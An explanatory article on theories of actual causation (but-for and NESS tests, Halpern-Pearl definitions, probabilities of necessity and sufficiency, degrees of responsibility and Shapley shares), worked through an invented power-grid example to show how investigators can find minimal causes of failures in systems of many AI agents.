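# Finding the minimal causes of catastrophes in systems with many AI agents

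## What does it mean to ask for the minimal cause of a catastrophe?

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that chooses its own actions, such as sending messages, running other software or moving a machine. Companies now let many such agents work side by side. When one of these systems fails badly, the record may hold thousands of actions, most of which made no difference. Looking for a minimal cause means looking for the few actions and omissions on which the disaster depended, and for the smallest change that would have averted it. Philosophers and lawyers worked on such questions long before there were AI agents, and computer scientists have given them a mathematical form since about 2000. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) extends that work to fleets of robots commanded by AI planners.

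### One event, or all events like it

Philosophers call the drought in "The drought caused the famine" an actual cause (or token cause), because the claim is about one drought and one famine. Drowsy driving is a general cause (or type cause) in "Drowsy driving causes crashes," which is about no particular crash. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). *Searching for actual causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether people want to know which facts brought about a particular outcome or which factors contribute to outcomes of some sort.

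Prediction requires knowing general causes. Someone who knows that overloads bring down power grids can say what another overload would probably do. An investigator already knows the outcome and many of the facts, and has to find out which facts mattered. General knowledge isn't enough to settle that. *Type and Token Causality*, a short introduction to the distinction, gives the example of an agent that pushes a block among obstacles. Any of the obstacles could get in the way, so all of them have a general causal relation to the block's movement, but in a given run only those close enough to the block affected its movement.

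Still, the investigator needs general knowledge to work out what would have happened if events had been different. To say that the famine would not have happened without the drought, they must know how harvests depend on rain. Halpern and Pearl build their method in *Causes and Explanations* on this use of general knowledge. Their models contain general facts, such as that lightning can start forest fires. They then apply their definition of a cause to the model to determine whether, for example, arson caused a particular fire on a given date.

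### Variables, equations and interventions

Halpern and Pearl use structural causal models. These consist of variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that specify how some variables depend on others. Whatever the modeller takes for granted (the wood is dry, there is oxygen in the air) goes into background variables, which have no equations of their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. If the gas is connected, the gas level equals the knob setting, from 0 to 3. If someone presses the igniter, the flame equals the gas level. Any meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat.

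An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream respond. Mathematically, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave every other equation alone. If we set the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame. This one-way dependence distinguishes a structural equation from an ordinary one, which can be rearranged freely. In the standard illustration, given in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), low air pressure produces a low barometer reading, but forcing the reading up doesn't raise the air pressure.

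Besides a model, an investigation needs an exact statement of what went wrong. Du and Chen let the system's operator declare it as a condition on the recorded state of the world that is either true or false at a given moment. The condition might be that a robot came closer to a person than the safety threshold allows, or that a finished product failed its acceptance test. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for agent systems whose records have to serve a later investigation, likewise begins with a recorded trace of the run and a harm condition. The choice of condition can change the investigation's answer, as a small example will show.

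### A blackout with two control agents and a monitor

Suppose that two control agents, A and B, each manage a power line on the same grid. One evening each of them overloads its line, and either overload alone is enough to bring the whole grid down. A third agent, the monitor M, could have cut the load in time but did not. Write A = 1 if agent A overloads its line, B = 1 if agent B does, M = 1 if the monitor cuts the load, and Y = 1 if the grid goes down. Then

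Y = (A or B) and not M

and the facts of the evening are A = 1, B = 1 and M = 0, which give Y = 1. Apart from the monitor, this is a familiar puzzle: Halpern, in *Actual Causality*, has two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest that a single match would burn down.

A set of conditions is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the remaining variables do. The overload by A together with the missing halt is sufficient, since the grid then goes down whether or not B overloads its line. All three facts of the evening together are sufficient too, but B's overload is only a passenger in that set. A sufficient set is minimal if no member can be dropped. Take the missing halt out of {A, no halt} and the monitor might have saved the grid; take out A's overload and there might have been nothing to save it from. The same goes for B, so the blackout has two minimal sufficient sets:

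- {A, no halt}
- {B, no halt}

Requiring a cause to be minimal excludes irrelevant events. Without this requirement, as Halpern remarks, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

A fact or set of facts is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it. To test this, we change the facts and check what happens to Y. A preventing set is a set of facts whose change would have averted the outcome, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a preventing set. With three yes-or-no variables, the evening could have gone differently in only seven ways, which is few enough to check by hand.

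| What changes | A | B | M | Grid down? | Minimal preventing set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no, B still overloads |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no, A still overloads |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| A and M | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no, M alone would do |
| B and M | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no, M alone would do |
| A, B and M | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no, M alone would do |

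So there are two minimal preventing sets, {M} and {A, B}. A change averts the blackout only if it breaks both sufficient sets. Supplying the halt is enough, because both sets include its absence. The other way is to remove A's overload from one set and B's from the other. Nobody can write out the table for a real system, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, so investigators have to search instead.

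The two preventing sets differ in size, so whether both are minimal depends on the definition. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a theoretical paper on explanations of machine-learning models, distinguishes a subset-minimal set, from which no member can be dropped, from a cardinally minimal set, which has the fewest members of all. Every cardinally minimal set is also subset-minimal, but the reverse does not hold. {A, B} is subset-minimal, since neither A nor B prevents the catastrophe alone, but {M} is smaller. Work on actual causes normally uses "minimal" to mean subset-minimal, as Halpern and Pearl's tradition and Reyd and colleagues do.

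The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a paper on losses made by financial agents, uses "minimal sufficient set" for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removes the loss. In the grid example, that description fits {M}, the smallest preventing set, and not {A, no halt}. When two papers seem to disagree about the minimal cause of a failure, it helps to check first whether one means what guaranteed the loss and the other means what would have removed it.

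### How much depends on the model

The minimal sets depend on the harm condition. Suppose each overload burns out its own line unless the monitor cuts the load, and the investigators define the catastrophe as the loss of both lines. The condition becomes "A and B and not M". The events of the evening are the same, but now changing either A or B alone would have averted the catastrophe.

The choice of variables matters as much. If we treat the monitor's silence as part of the background, the equation shrinks to "A or B", and the only minimal preventing set left is {A, B}. This rules out the monitor as a cause without any evidence that it wasn't one. *CausalLoss-Fin* similarly criticizes several earlier methods for tracing the failures of AI agents because they intervene only on the agents' steps, so they can never identify a fault in the surrounding infrastructure as the cause.

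Halpern and Pearl accept that a cause is always relative to a model. They see this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better, which they observe is often what informal and legal disputes are about. Halpern gives the example of a traffic accident that an engineer attributes to bad road design, a mechanic to bad brakes, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's depression. He finds all four answers reasonable, because each expert takes different things for granted. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, the structural equations can still describe objective features of the world, which anyone can in principle check by intervening, though people who agree on every equation may differ over what to call the cause.

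The monitor's contribution was an omission, and some philosophers deny that omissions can be causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites David Armstrong, who held that only positive factors drive events in nature. This dispute matters less to an investigator who wants to know what would have averted the blackout, because M = 0 is a value like any other, and changing it changes Y. The practical problem is that there are too many omissions. For example, the mayor did not cut the load that evening either. Du and Chen limit the number by giving an omission its own variable only where someone had a duty to act.

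### Cause, blame and repair

After a disaster, several parties want different answers. Du and Chen list the operator who must decide what to fix, the insurer who prices the loss, the regulator who demands an account, and the vendor whose component is blamed. The people who were hurt belong on the list too.

An injured party usually has to show that someone's conduct was a cause in fact of the injury. Halpern imagines a driver who admits that it was pouring with rain and that he was drunk, but sues the carmaker on the grounds that faulty brakes caused the accident. The suit depends on what caused this particular crash, not on how often rain or drink causes crashes in general. On the grid, a factory that lost power might sue the owner of agent A, who would reply that B's overload would have blacked out the factory anyway. The owner of B could say the same about A. A plain but-for test asks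 only whether the outcome would have occurred without the accused action, so it would clear both owners.

A regulator needs to know more than what caused a catastrophe. Du and Chen report their findings under the four headings of negligence law: which duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference to the outcome, and what harm resulted. An agent can breach a duty without changing the outcome. If an agent skipped a compulsory log entry that evening, for example, the grid would still have gone down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifying the agent that caused an outcome does not establish who authorised it to act. It also describes cases with no decisive step, where the harm resulted from many individually reasonable actions and only the participating agents together can be held responsible. In such cases, an investigator who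 insists on one culprit will wrongly blame a single agent.

Blame, unlike causation, depends on what an actor knew. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, perhaps he is not to blame. They add that in law, what he should have known may count for more than what he did know. Agent A might be in the doctor's position if a faulty sensor had reported spare capacity on its line. In their other example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. Only that man causes the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, which Chockler and Halpern compute from the situations he considered possible. This is not yet moral blame, because their definitions deliberately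 leave out intentions and the alternatives that a person had.

The operator's question is about the future. Repairing the monitor may be the right choice, since {M} is the smallest change that would have saved the grid that evening, but it would leave in service two agents that overload lines, with only one safeguard behind them. The operator would also have to change the rule the monitor follows, not just its decision on one evening, and a monitor that cuts the load more readily will sometimes do so when no cut is needed. To weigh that, she needs general, predictive knowledge of how often overloads happen and how much harm a needless cut does, which the size of a preventing set doesn't provide.

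Some philosophers tie cause more closely to repair. *Cause and Norm* (2009) proposes that the concept of an actual cause serves to pick out suitable targets for intervention. Prediction does not require the concept, because someone who knows how each event depends on the others can already work out what any change would do. The paper's evidence is an experiment about a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor have each taken one. Assistants were allowed to take pens, but professors were not. Stopping either of them would have left a pen on the desk, yet people agreed that the professor had caused the problem (5.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7) and disagreed that the assistant had.

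That is good evidence about how people use the word "cause", but it has limits as a guide to repairs, as another example in the same paper shows. An assassin poisons a drink and the victim dies, but a backup was ready to poison it if the assassin hadn't. Only the assassin caused the death, but saving the victim would have required stopping both of them.

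## When does the but-for test fail, and what does a test of sufficiency add?

The but-for test counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. David Hume described a cause this way in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He seems to have thought this meant the same as saying that things like the effect always follow things like the cause. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that these are quite different claims. The first makes a cause necessary for its effect, while the second makes it sufficient.

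Philosophers and lawyers have mostly worked with necessity. The philosopher David Lewis gave this approach its modern form in 1973. On his account, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, or if a chain of such dependences connects the two. Robertson (2009) describes how courts apply the but-for test in compensation claims. They imagine what would have happened without the defendant's misconduct and ask whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the test's "virtual universality".

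### How the test clears an agent that did it

The owners of A and B could each truthfully say that the blackout would have happened without their own agent's overload. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither overload caused the blackout, and the only cause was the silence of the monitor, M.

The two overloads pass the but-for test as a pair. But if the factory sues only A's owner, the court has to decide whether A's overload was a cause, and the result for the pair doesn't settle that. Testing pairs also gives the wrong answer when one member did nothing.

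Suppose that the grid's software carries out only the first overload command to reach it and blocks any later one. A's command arrives first. B, a backup, sends its own command a second later and the software blocks it. Write LA = 1 if A's line really is overloaded, and LB = 1 if B's is. Then

LA = A

LB = B and not LA

Y = (LA or LB) and not M

With A = 1, B = 1 and M = 0, only A's line is overloaded, and the grid goes down. If A is set to 0, the software no longer blocks B's command, so LB becomes 1 and the grid still goes down. A again fails the but-for test, although A's overload was the only one that happened. Lewis's chains don't help, because forcing LA to 0 also lets B's command through, so the blackout doesn't depend on LA either.

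The minimal preventing sets are the same as on the original evening, {M} and {A, B}. So an investigator who looks only at what would have averted the blackout can't tell overdetermination, where both overloads struck, from preemption, where A's overload cut off B's. The difference may not matter to the operator, who has to deal with both agents either way, but it matters a good deal to B's owner.

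American courts can get around the problem by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Wright (2001) objects in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the phrase combines two separate questions, whether the conduct contributed to the harm and whether the law should hold the defendant responsible for it. Robertson would keep the phrase only for cases where several forces were each sufficient to cause the harm on their own. Wright replies that courts might as well ask directly about sufficiency in those cases.

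### From necessary conditions to sufficient sets

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot. According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together guaranteed the fire, and that the other conditions in the set would not have guaranteed it without the short-circuit. He called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

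On the grid, A's overload is an INUS condition. It is insufficient by itself but a necessary part of the sufficient set {A, no halt}, and that set is unnecessary because {B, no halt} is also sufficient. The monitor's omission belongs to both sets, so it is necessary as well as an INUS condition. Mackie gives a parallel example from cricket, in which a wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets hurt during a match. His side loses his batting and a catch he would have taken, and either loss alone would have been enough for defeat. His injury belongs to both sufficient sets, so Mackie does not hesitate to call it the cause of the defeat.

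Strictly, even {A, no halt} is not sufficient, since an earthquake might have cut A's line before A could do harm. Mackie excludes such cases by making every causal claim relative to a "field" of circumstances taken for granted, which are much like the background variables of a structural causal model.

For an INUS condition to be a cause of a particular event, Mackie also requires that the rest of its sufficient set was present and that no sufficient set without it was complete. In an example he takes from the philosopher Michael Scriven, a man's condition at four o'clock guarantees a stroke at 4.55 and death at five, but an unrelated heart attack at 4.50 kills him at five instead. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it removed something that the other route to death needed, so only the set containing the heart attack was complete. The second requirement also gives the right answer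 for the blocked backup, because A's command removed the open channel that B's command needed.

But the same requirement excludes both A and B on the original evening. Mackie accepts this. He says that when two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment, people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer. He leaves readers free to add a rule that counts both as causes.

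The legal scholar Richard Wright supplied such a rule in 1985 with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition was a cause if it was needed to make some set of actually existing conditions sufficient for the outcome, even if another sufficient set also existed. A's overload passes because it is needed in the set {A, no halt}, B's because it is needed in {B, no halt}, and the monitor's omission because it is needed in either set. Wright drew on Mackie and on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* (1959) contained what *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* calls a "largely identical test". Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a corollary of the NESS test that works only when there is no overdetermination.

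The difference between the tests grows with the number of agents. Suppose that seven agents overload their lines and any three overloads are enough to bring the grid down. No single overload is a but-for cause, and neither is any group of four, since the other three would still cause the failure. Each of the seven overloads passes the NESS test, because it forms a sufficient set with any two others, and that set needs all three. There are 35 such sets. The NESS test therefore identifies all seven contributors, which the but-for test misses, but it doesn't rank them or show that the operator would have had to stop five of them to prevent the failure.

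It also doesn't decide who pays. A's owner may still argue that the factory would have lost power anyway. Wright and Puppe treat this argument as a limit on liability that people often mistake for the but-for test. In their account, it succeeds only if something nobody was responsible for would almost certainly have caused the harm. The argument might therefore work if lightning would have cut the power, but not if another company's misbehaving agent would have.

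### The backup that never acted

A loose reading of the NESS test gives the wrong answer about the blocked backup. The set {B's command, no halt} guarantees the blackout, because B's command gets through if A has sent none, and A's overload takes down the grid if A has sent one. B's command is a necessary element of the set, so the loose reading counts it as a cause, although it never reached the line.

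Wright replies that a set can logically guarantee an outcome without bringing it about. He distinguishes "lawful" sufficiency, where the outcome can be deduced from the conditions, from "causal" sufficiency. For causal sufficiency, every condition in the "if" part of a causal law must actually hold, and the outcome must be what the "then" part describes. Like structural equations, causal laws also run only from cause to effect. The law that leads from B's command to an overload of B's line requires that nothing block the command. That condition did not hold, so the first step in the chain from B's command to the blackout did not occur.

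Defining a cause with the help of causal laws may look circular, which would matter to a philosopher who hoped to explain causation in terms of something else. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, examined this pairing of preemption with the two kinds of sufficiency, and called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on the subject. Strevens (2007), rereading Mackie's theory, instead takes physical causal connections for granted and asks what people say about them when they name a cause. An investigator who already has a model of the grid can do the same, because the model's equations specify which mechanisms exist.

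*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses such equations to make Wright's reply exact. A condition is a direct NESS cause of an outcome if it and other actual conditions together fix the outcome through the outcome's own equation, and those other conditions would not fix it alone. A NESS cause is anything linked to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes. On the evening of the blocked backup, A's command directly caused the overload of A's line, and that overload, together with the missing halt, directly caused the blackout. B's command could act only through LB, but A's overload kept LB at 0 whatever B did, so no chain leads from B's command to the blackout.

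This formal version still counts too many things as causes. Suppose that on another evening A sends no command and B's command gets through. A's inaction leaves LA at 0, so the channel stays open, and B overloads its line and brings down the grid. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the test counts A's inaction as a cause of the blackout. Beckers finds the same kind of result unacceptable in a standard example where Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at a bottle. If only Billy throws, the plain test counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause of the bottle's breaking.

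His remedy is to require a difference between the action and some alternative, as well as a chain from the action to the outcome. In earlier work with Joost Vennekens, he required that some alternative would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. That is too strict, because it implies that A was not a cause on the evening when its command arrived first. Holding back would also have led to the blackout, through B. The counterfactual NESS test, or CNESS, compares the chains instead. An action is a cause if it leads to the outcome along some chain, and some alternative would not have led there along the same chain or any part of it.

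- When A's command gets in first, it works through LA alone. Restraint would have worked through LA and LB, which is a different and longer route, so A's command is a cause.
- When A holds back and B's command gets through, A's restraint works through LA and LB. A command from A would have worked through LA, which is part of that route, so A's restraint is not a cause.

CNESS therefore counts both overloads as causes on the original evening, only A's command on the evening of the blocked backup, and the missing halt on both evenings. It is one of many proposals. Halpern and Pearl handle the blocked backup by holding some variables at their actual values while they change the suspected cause, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) develops twelve more definitions from the idea behind NESS. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021),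 Wright claims that academics generally accept his test and that courts that have heard of it increasingly do too. He invented the test, so he is not a neutral judge, and the article on Scots law still argues that the Scottish courts should consider it.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

All these tests assume that the investigators know exactly which events follow from which, but often they know only the probabilities. Suppose an overload no longer brings the grid down every time. On an evening when A overloads its line, the grid fails with probability p1 = 0.02. Without the overload, it fails with probability p0 = 0.005. If A overloads its line one evening and the grid fails, how likely is it that the overload was necessary for the failure?

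The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two quantities for such questions, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2000, shows how to estimate them. The probability of necessity (PN), which applies after a disaster, is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency (PS), which applies when nothing has gone wrong yet, is the chance that the factor would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

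Nobody can observe the same evening both with and without the overload, so calculating either number takes assumptions. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that A's overloads don't tend to fall on evenings when the grid is at greater or lesser risk for some other reason. The other is that an overload never prevents a blackout. Now picture 1,000 evenings. With an overload on each, the grid fails on 20 of them. Without any, it fails on 5. Since overloads never prevent a blackout, the 5 are among the 20, and the other 15 blackouts needed the overload. So

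PN = 15/20 = 1 − p0/p1 = 0.75

Without overloads, the grid would have survived 995 of the evenings, and an overload would have brought it down on 15 of those. So

PS = 15/995 = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) ≈ 0.015

The overload was probably necessary for the blackout but far from sufficient, which is typical of the causes of rare disasters. PN depends only on how many times the factor multiplies the risk. If both risks were a hundred times smaller, PN would still be 0.75, while PS would fall to about 0.00015. PS can never exceed p1, which is small if a disaster stays rare even when the factor is present. For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence that an agent is safe. With the original risks, and if the evenings are independent of one another, the chance that an agent overloads its line on fifty evenings without a blackout is better than one in three.

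A factor's probability of sufficiency (PS) depends on how many conditions the investigator includes in it. For example, an overload on the hottest day of the year with the monitor switched off might be nearly sufficient for a disaster. Not every factor in a rare disaster has a high probability of necessity (PN). A factor that barely changes the risk has a PN near zero, however prominent it is in the logs.

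Climate scientists already use these probabilities to estimate how far human influence caused a particular heatwave or flood. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) defines p1 as the probability of the event in the world as it is, and p0 as its probability in a counterfactual world without human influence on the climate. The field's usual measure, the fraction of attributable risk, is PN, calculated as 1 − p0/p1. A heatwave like Europe's in 2003 can have a high PN and a low PS, because greenhouse gases can make such heat many times more likely without guaranteeing it in any given summer. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) therefore distinguishes necessary causes, sufficient causes and causes that are both. The probability that a factor is both can't exceed the smaller of PN and PS, so a low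 probability of being both isn't evidence that the factor played no part.

The assumption that the factor never prevents harm may not hold in climate attribution either, because warming makes some extremes rarer. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses a measure that can show human influence lowering a risk as well as raising it. Both probabilities also come from the far tail of a distribution, where few observations are available to check them. Estimates for a rare failure among AI agents would have the same weakness, and p0 would depend on how the other agents behave once A stops overloading its line.

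Tian and Pearl report that courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. If a factor more than doubles the risk, the probability of necessity (PN) is above one half, which matches the civil standard of "more probable than not". Wright and Puppe disagree with deciding cases this way. They argue that a court should believe that the defendant caused this particular injury, and that a statistical probability alone isn't enough for that belief.

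### When the assumptions fail

Suppose that overloads sometimes save the grid, perhaps by relieving a neighbouring line. The figures of 20 and 5 blackouts per 1,000 evenings would then fit a different story, in which the overload caused all 20 and prevented 5 others. Tian and Pearl work out the whole range of stories that fit the data. They write down every combination of what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and find the highest and lowest values of PN and PS that the observed frequencies allow. For a rare outcome whose risk the factor raises, with no confounding, the limits are

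1 − p0/p1 ≤ PN ≤ 1

(p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) ≤ PS ≤ p1/(1 − p0)

On the grid, PN is between 0.75 and 1, and PS is between 0.015 and 0.020. The conclusion still holds, because the overload was at least 75% likely to have been necessary but was far from sufficient.

Confounding does more damage. If A overloads its line mainly on hot evenings, when heavy demand already strains the grid, the logs will show more blackouts after overloads even if the overloads are harmless. Tian and Pearl show that logs alone then leave PN anywhere from 0 to 1. An experiment that switches the factor on and off at random leaves it just as open, because it shows the effect on evenings in general and not on those when A would have chosen to overload. Together, the two kinds of data can narrow the range. Let r be the overall rate of the outcome in the logs, q the rate when an experimenter keeps the factor off, s the share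 of logged cases with both factor and outcome, and n the share with neither. Then

(r − q)/s ≤ PN ≤ (1 − q − n)/s

with 0 and 1 as limits whenever the formula goes beyond them.

Their example is an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who had chosen to take a certain drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The maker argues that the drug barely matters, and the trial alone suggests a PN of 0.125. But among patients who chose for themselves, only 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. In a group of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the trial implies that 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and PN is 1. In the formula, r = 0.015, q = 0.014 and s = 0.001,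 which makes the lower limit exactly 1.

Tian and Pearl say they contrived these figures, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. If the trial had found 14.5 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the lower limit would have dropped to 0.5. Still, the example shows why a grid operator should keep the grid's ordinary logs even if she can rerun evenings in a simulator with A's overloads removed.

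These limits are sharp, meaning that tightening them requires further data or assumptions. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, tightens them by measuring other characteristics of the cases, such as the temperature on each evening. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of which variables affect which. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives limits for factors and outcomes with more than two values, such as the size of an overload and the extent of a blackout. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that those limits are also sharp.

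Better limits don't solve the problem of backups, because PN is the probability that the but-for test is met. The grid would certainly have gone down without A's overload on both the original evening and the evening of the blocked backup, so A's PN is 0 on both. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN and PS are too crude for events that unfold in several stages. They write that the definition of a cause must then include the process that leads from cause to effect.

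## How do Halpern and Pearl define a cause, and how is responsibility graded?

Halpern and Pearl bring the process between cause and effect into their definition by asking the but-for question while holding some of the other variables fixed. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, call this the dominant definition, although they want to replace it. Halpern and Pearl first published it in 2001 and corrected it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. All three versions have the same three clauses. A fact, or a set of facts, is an actual cause of an outcome if

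1. the facts and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, under some permitted setting of other variables;
3. no smaller part of the set passes the first two clauses.

The versions differ only in the second clause, over which settings they permit.

In the 2005 version, an investigator may set other variables to values they did not actually have. To test A's overload, she imagines that B did not overload its line. The grid would then have gone down if A overloaded its line but not otherwise, so A's overload is a cause. By the same test, B's overload is also a cause.

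In the 2015 version, she may freeze variables only at the values they actually had. The frozen variables form the witness set. With B frozen at 1, the grid goes down whatever A does, so A's overload is not a cause by itself. Changing both A and B would have saved the grid, but changing only one would not, so {A, B} is a cause and A's overload is part of it. The missing halt is a but-for cause, and every but-for cause is a cause in all three versions.

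So on the original evening, the causes in the 2015 sense are the minimal preventing sets, {M} and {A, B}. That model has no variables between the agents' actions and the blackout, so freezing variables makes no difference.

Calling A's overload only part of a cause sounds odd, but Halpern replies that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. He also sees an advantage in the stricter wording, because it distinguishes the case where either overload was enough to bring down the grid from the case where both were needed. Under the 2015 version, each overload is a cause on its own only if both were needed. The 2005 version calls each overload a cause in both cases.

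### The trouble with imagined values

Letting the investigator imagine other values can implicate actions that had nothing to do with the outcome. In an example that Halpern takes from Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man loads his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counted loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because it would have been decisive if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version also requires that the outcome still occur if the investigator undoes any of her imagined changes while leaving the suspected cause in place. Undoing only the second man's imagined shot means that nobody fires and the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun is no longer a cause.

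The safeguard doesn't always work. If a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, the 2005 version counts only the 17 votes as causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, the 2 votes for the runner-up become causes of the victory too. Had 8 of the winner's voters chosen the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8. If one of the runner-up's voters had then done the same, the winner and the third candidate would have tied with 9 votes each.

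Safety measures can get undeserved credit in the same way. On a quiet evening, neither agent overloads its line, but the monitor cuts the load anyway. Under the 2005 version, the cut is a cause of the grid staying up, because it would have saved the grid if A had overloaded its line. An operator who counted the monitor's successes this way would greatly overestimate them. Under the 2015 version, the cut is only part of a cause, together with A's restraint or B's. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned.

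Halpern proves that every part of a cause in the 2015 sense is also a cause in both earlier senses. The election example shows that the reverse is false. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Freezing the blocked backup

On the evening of the blocked backup, A's command overloaded its line, so LA was 1. B's line followed the equation LB = B and not LA, so LB was 0 even though B had sent a command. Under the but-for test, A was not a cause.

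Under the 2015 definition, the investigator may freeze LB at 0, since B's line was not overloaded. With LB frozen, setting A to 0 leaves both lines sound and the grid stays up. A's command is therefore a cause, with {LB} as its witness set. To test B's command, she sets B to 0. LA is still 1 and the monitor is still silent, so the grid goes down whichever variables she freezes, and B's command isn't a cause. It isn't part of one either, because any set containing B that passes the second clause also passes without B.

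Freezing LB lets the investigator use the fact that only A's command took effect. The investigator can then distinguish this evening from the original one, which was not possible using the minimal preventing sets.

The method requires a model without feedback, meaning that its variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. To avoid feedback when agents react to one another, the modeller can give each agent a separate variable for each time step.

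### How close each agent came to being decisive

Halpern compares an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. In both, each of the winner's voters is a cause or part of a cause of the victory, but it seems wrong to hold them equally responsible. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a degree of responsibility,

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that the investigator must change before the action becomes decisive. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must change sides before any one vote decides the result, so the degree is 1/6.

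On the original evening, the missing halt was decisive without any other change, so the monitor's degree is 1. A's overload becomes decisive once B's is removed, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2. If seven agents overload their lines and any three overloads are enough, four of the others have to stop before a given agent is decisive, so each agent's degree is 1/5.

The three degrees on the original evening add up to 2, and those of the seven agents add up to 7/5. Each degree measures how close one agent was to being decisive, and two agents can both be fully decisive for the same blackout. As Du and Chen point out, the degrees are not shares of a total, so they don't help a court that has to divide a bill.

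### Dividing the blackout into shares

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together, does produce shares. Applying it to the grid means considering what happens if the investigator corrects the agents one after another until the blackout no longer occurs. Correcting A or B means removing its overload, and correcting M means supplying the halt. The three agents can be corrected in six possible orders.

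| Order of correction | Agent whose correction saves the grid |
|---|---|
| A, B, M | B |
| A, M, B | M |
| B, A, M | A |
| B, M, A | M |
| M, A, B | M |
| M, B, A | M |

An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its correction prevents the blackout. M's correction does so in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3, and A and B each have a value of 1/6. The values add up to one because exactly one correction prevents the blackout in each order. Chockler and Halpern calculate each agent's degree of responsibility separately, so the degrees need not add up to any particular total.

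*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents whose actions have uncertain results. *HANSARD*, the design for agent systems whose records must serve a later investigation, also uses the Shapley value, but the investigator suppresses an agent instead of correcting it, so the other agents find nothing where its output would have been. Suppressing a monitor that did nothing has no effect, so the monitor would get 0, and A and B would get 1/2 each. Anyone who reports Shapley values for an accident that involved an omission therefore has to specify what they did to the agent that failed to act.

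The Shapley value is also the same for both evenings. Correcting the agents has the same results when the software blocks B's command, so B would again get 1/6, although its command never reached the line. Du and Chen first discard commands whose effects never arrived, then grade the rest by degree of responsibility instead of Shapley shares.

### The disagreement over the 2015 version

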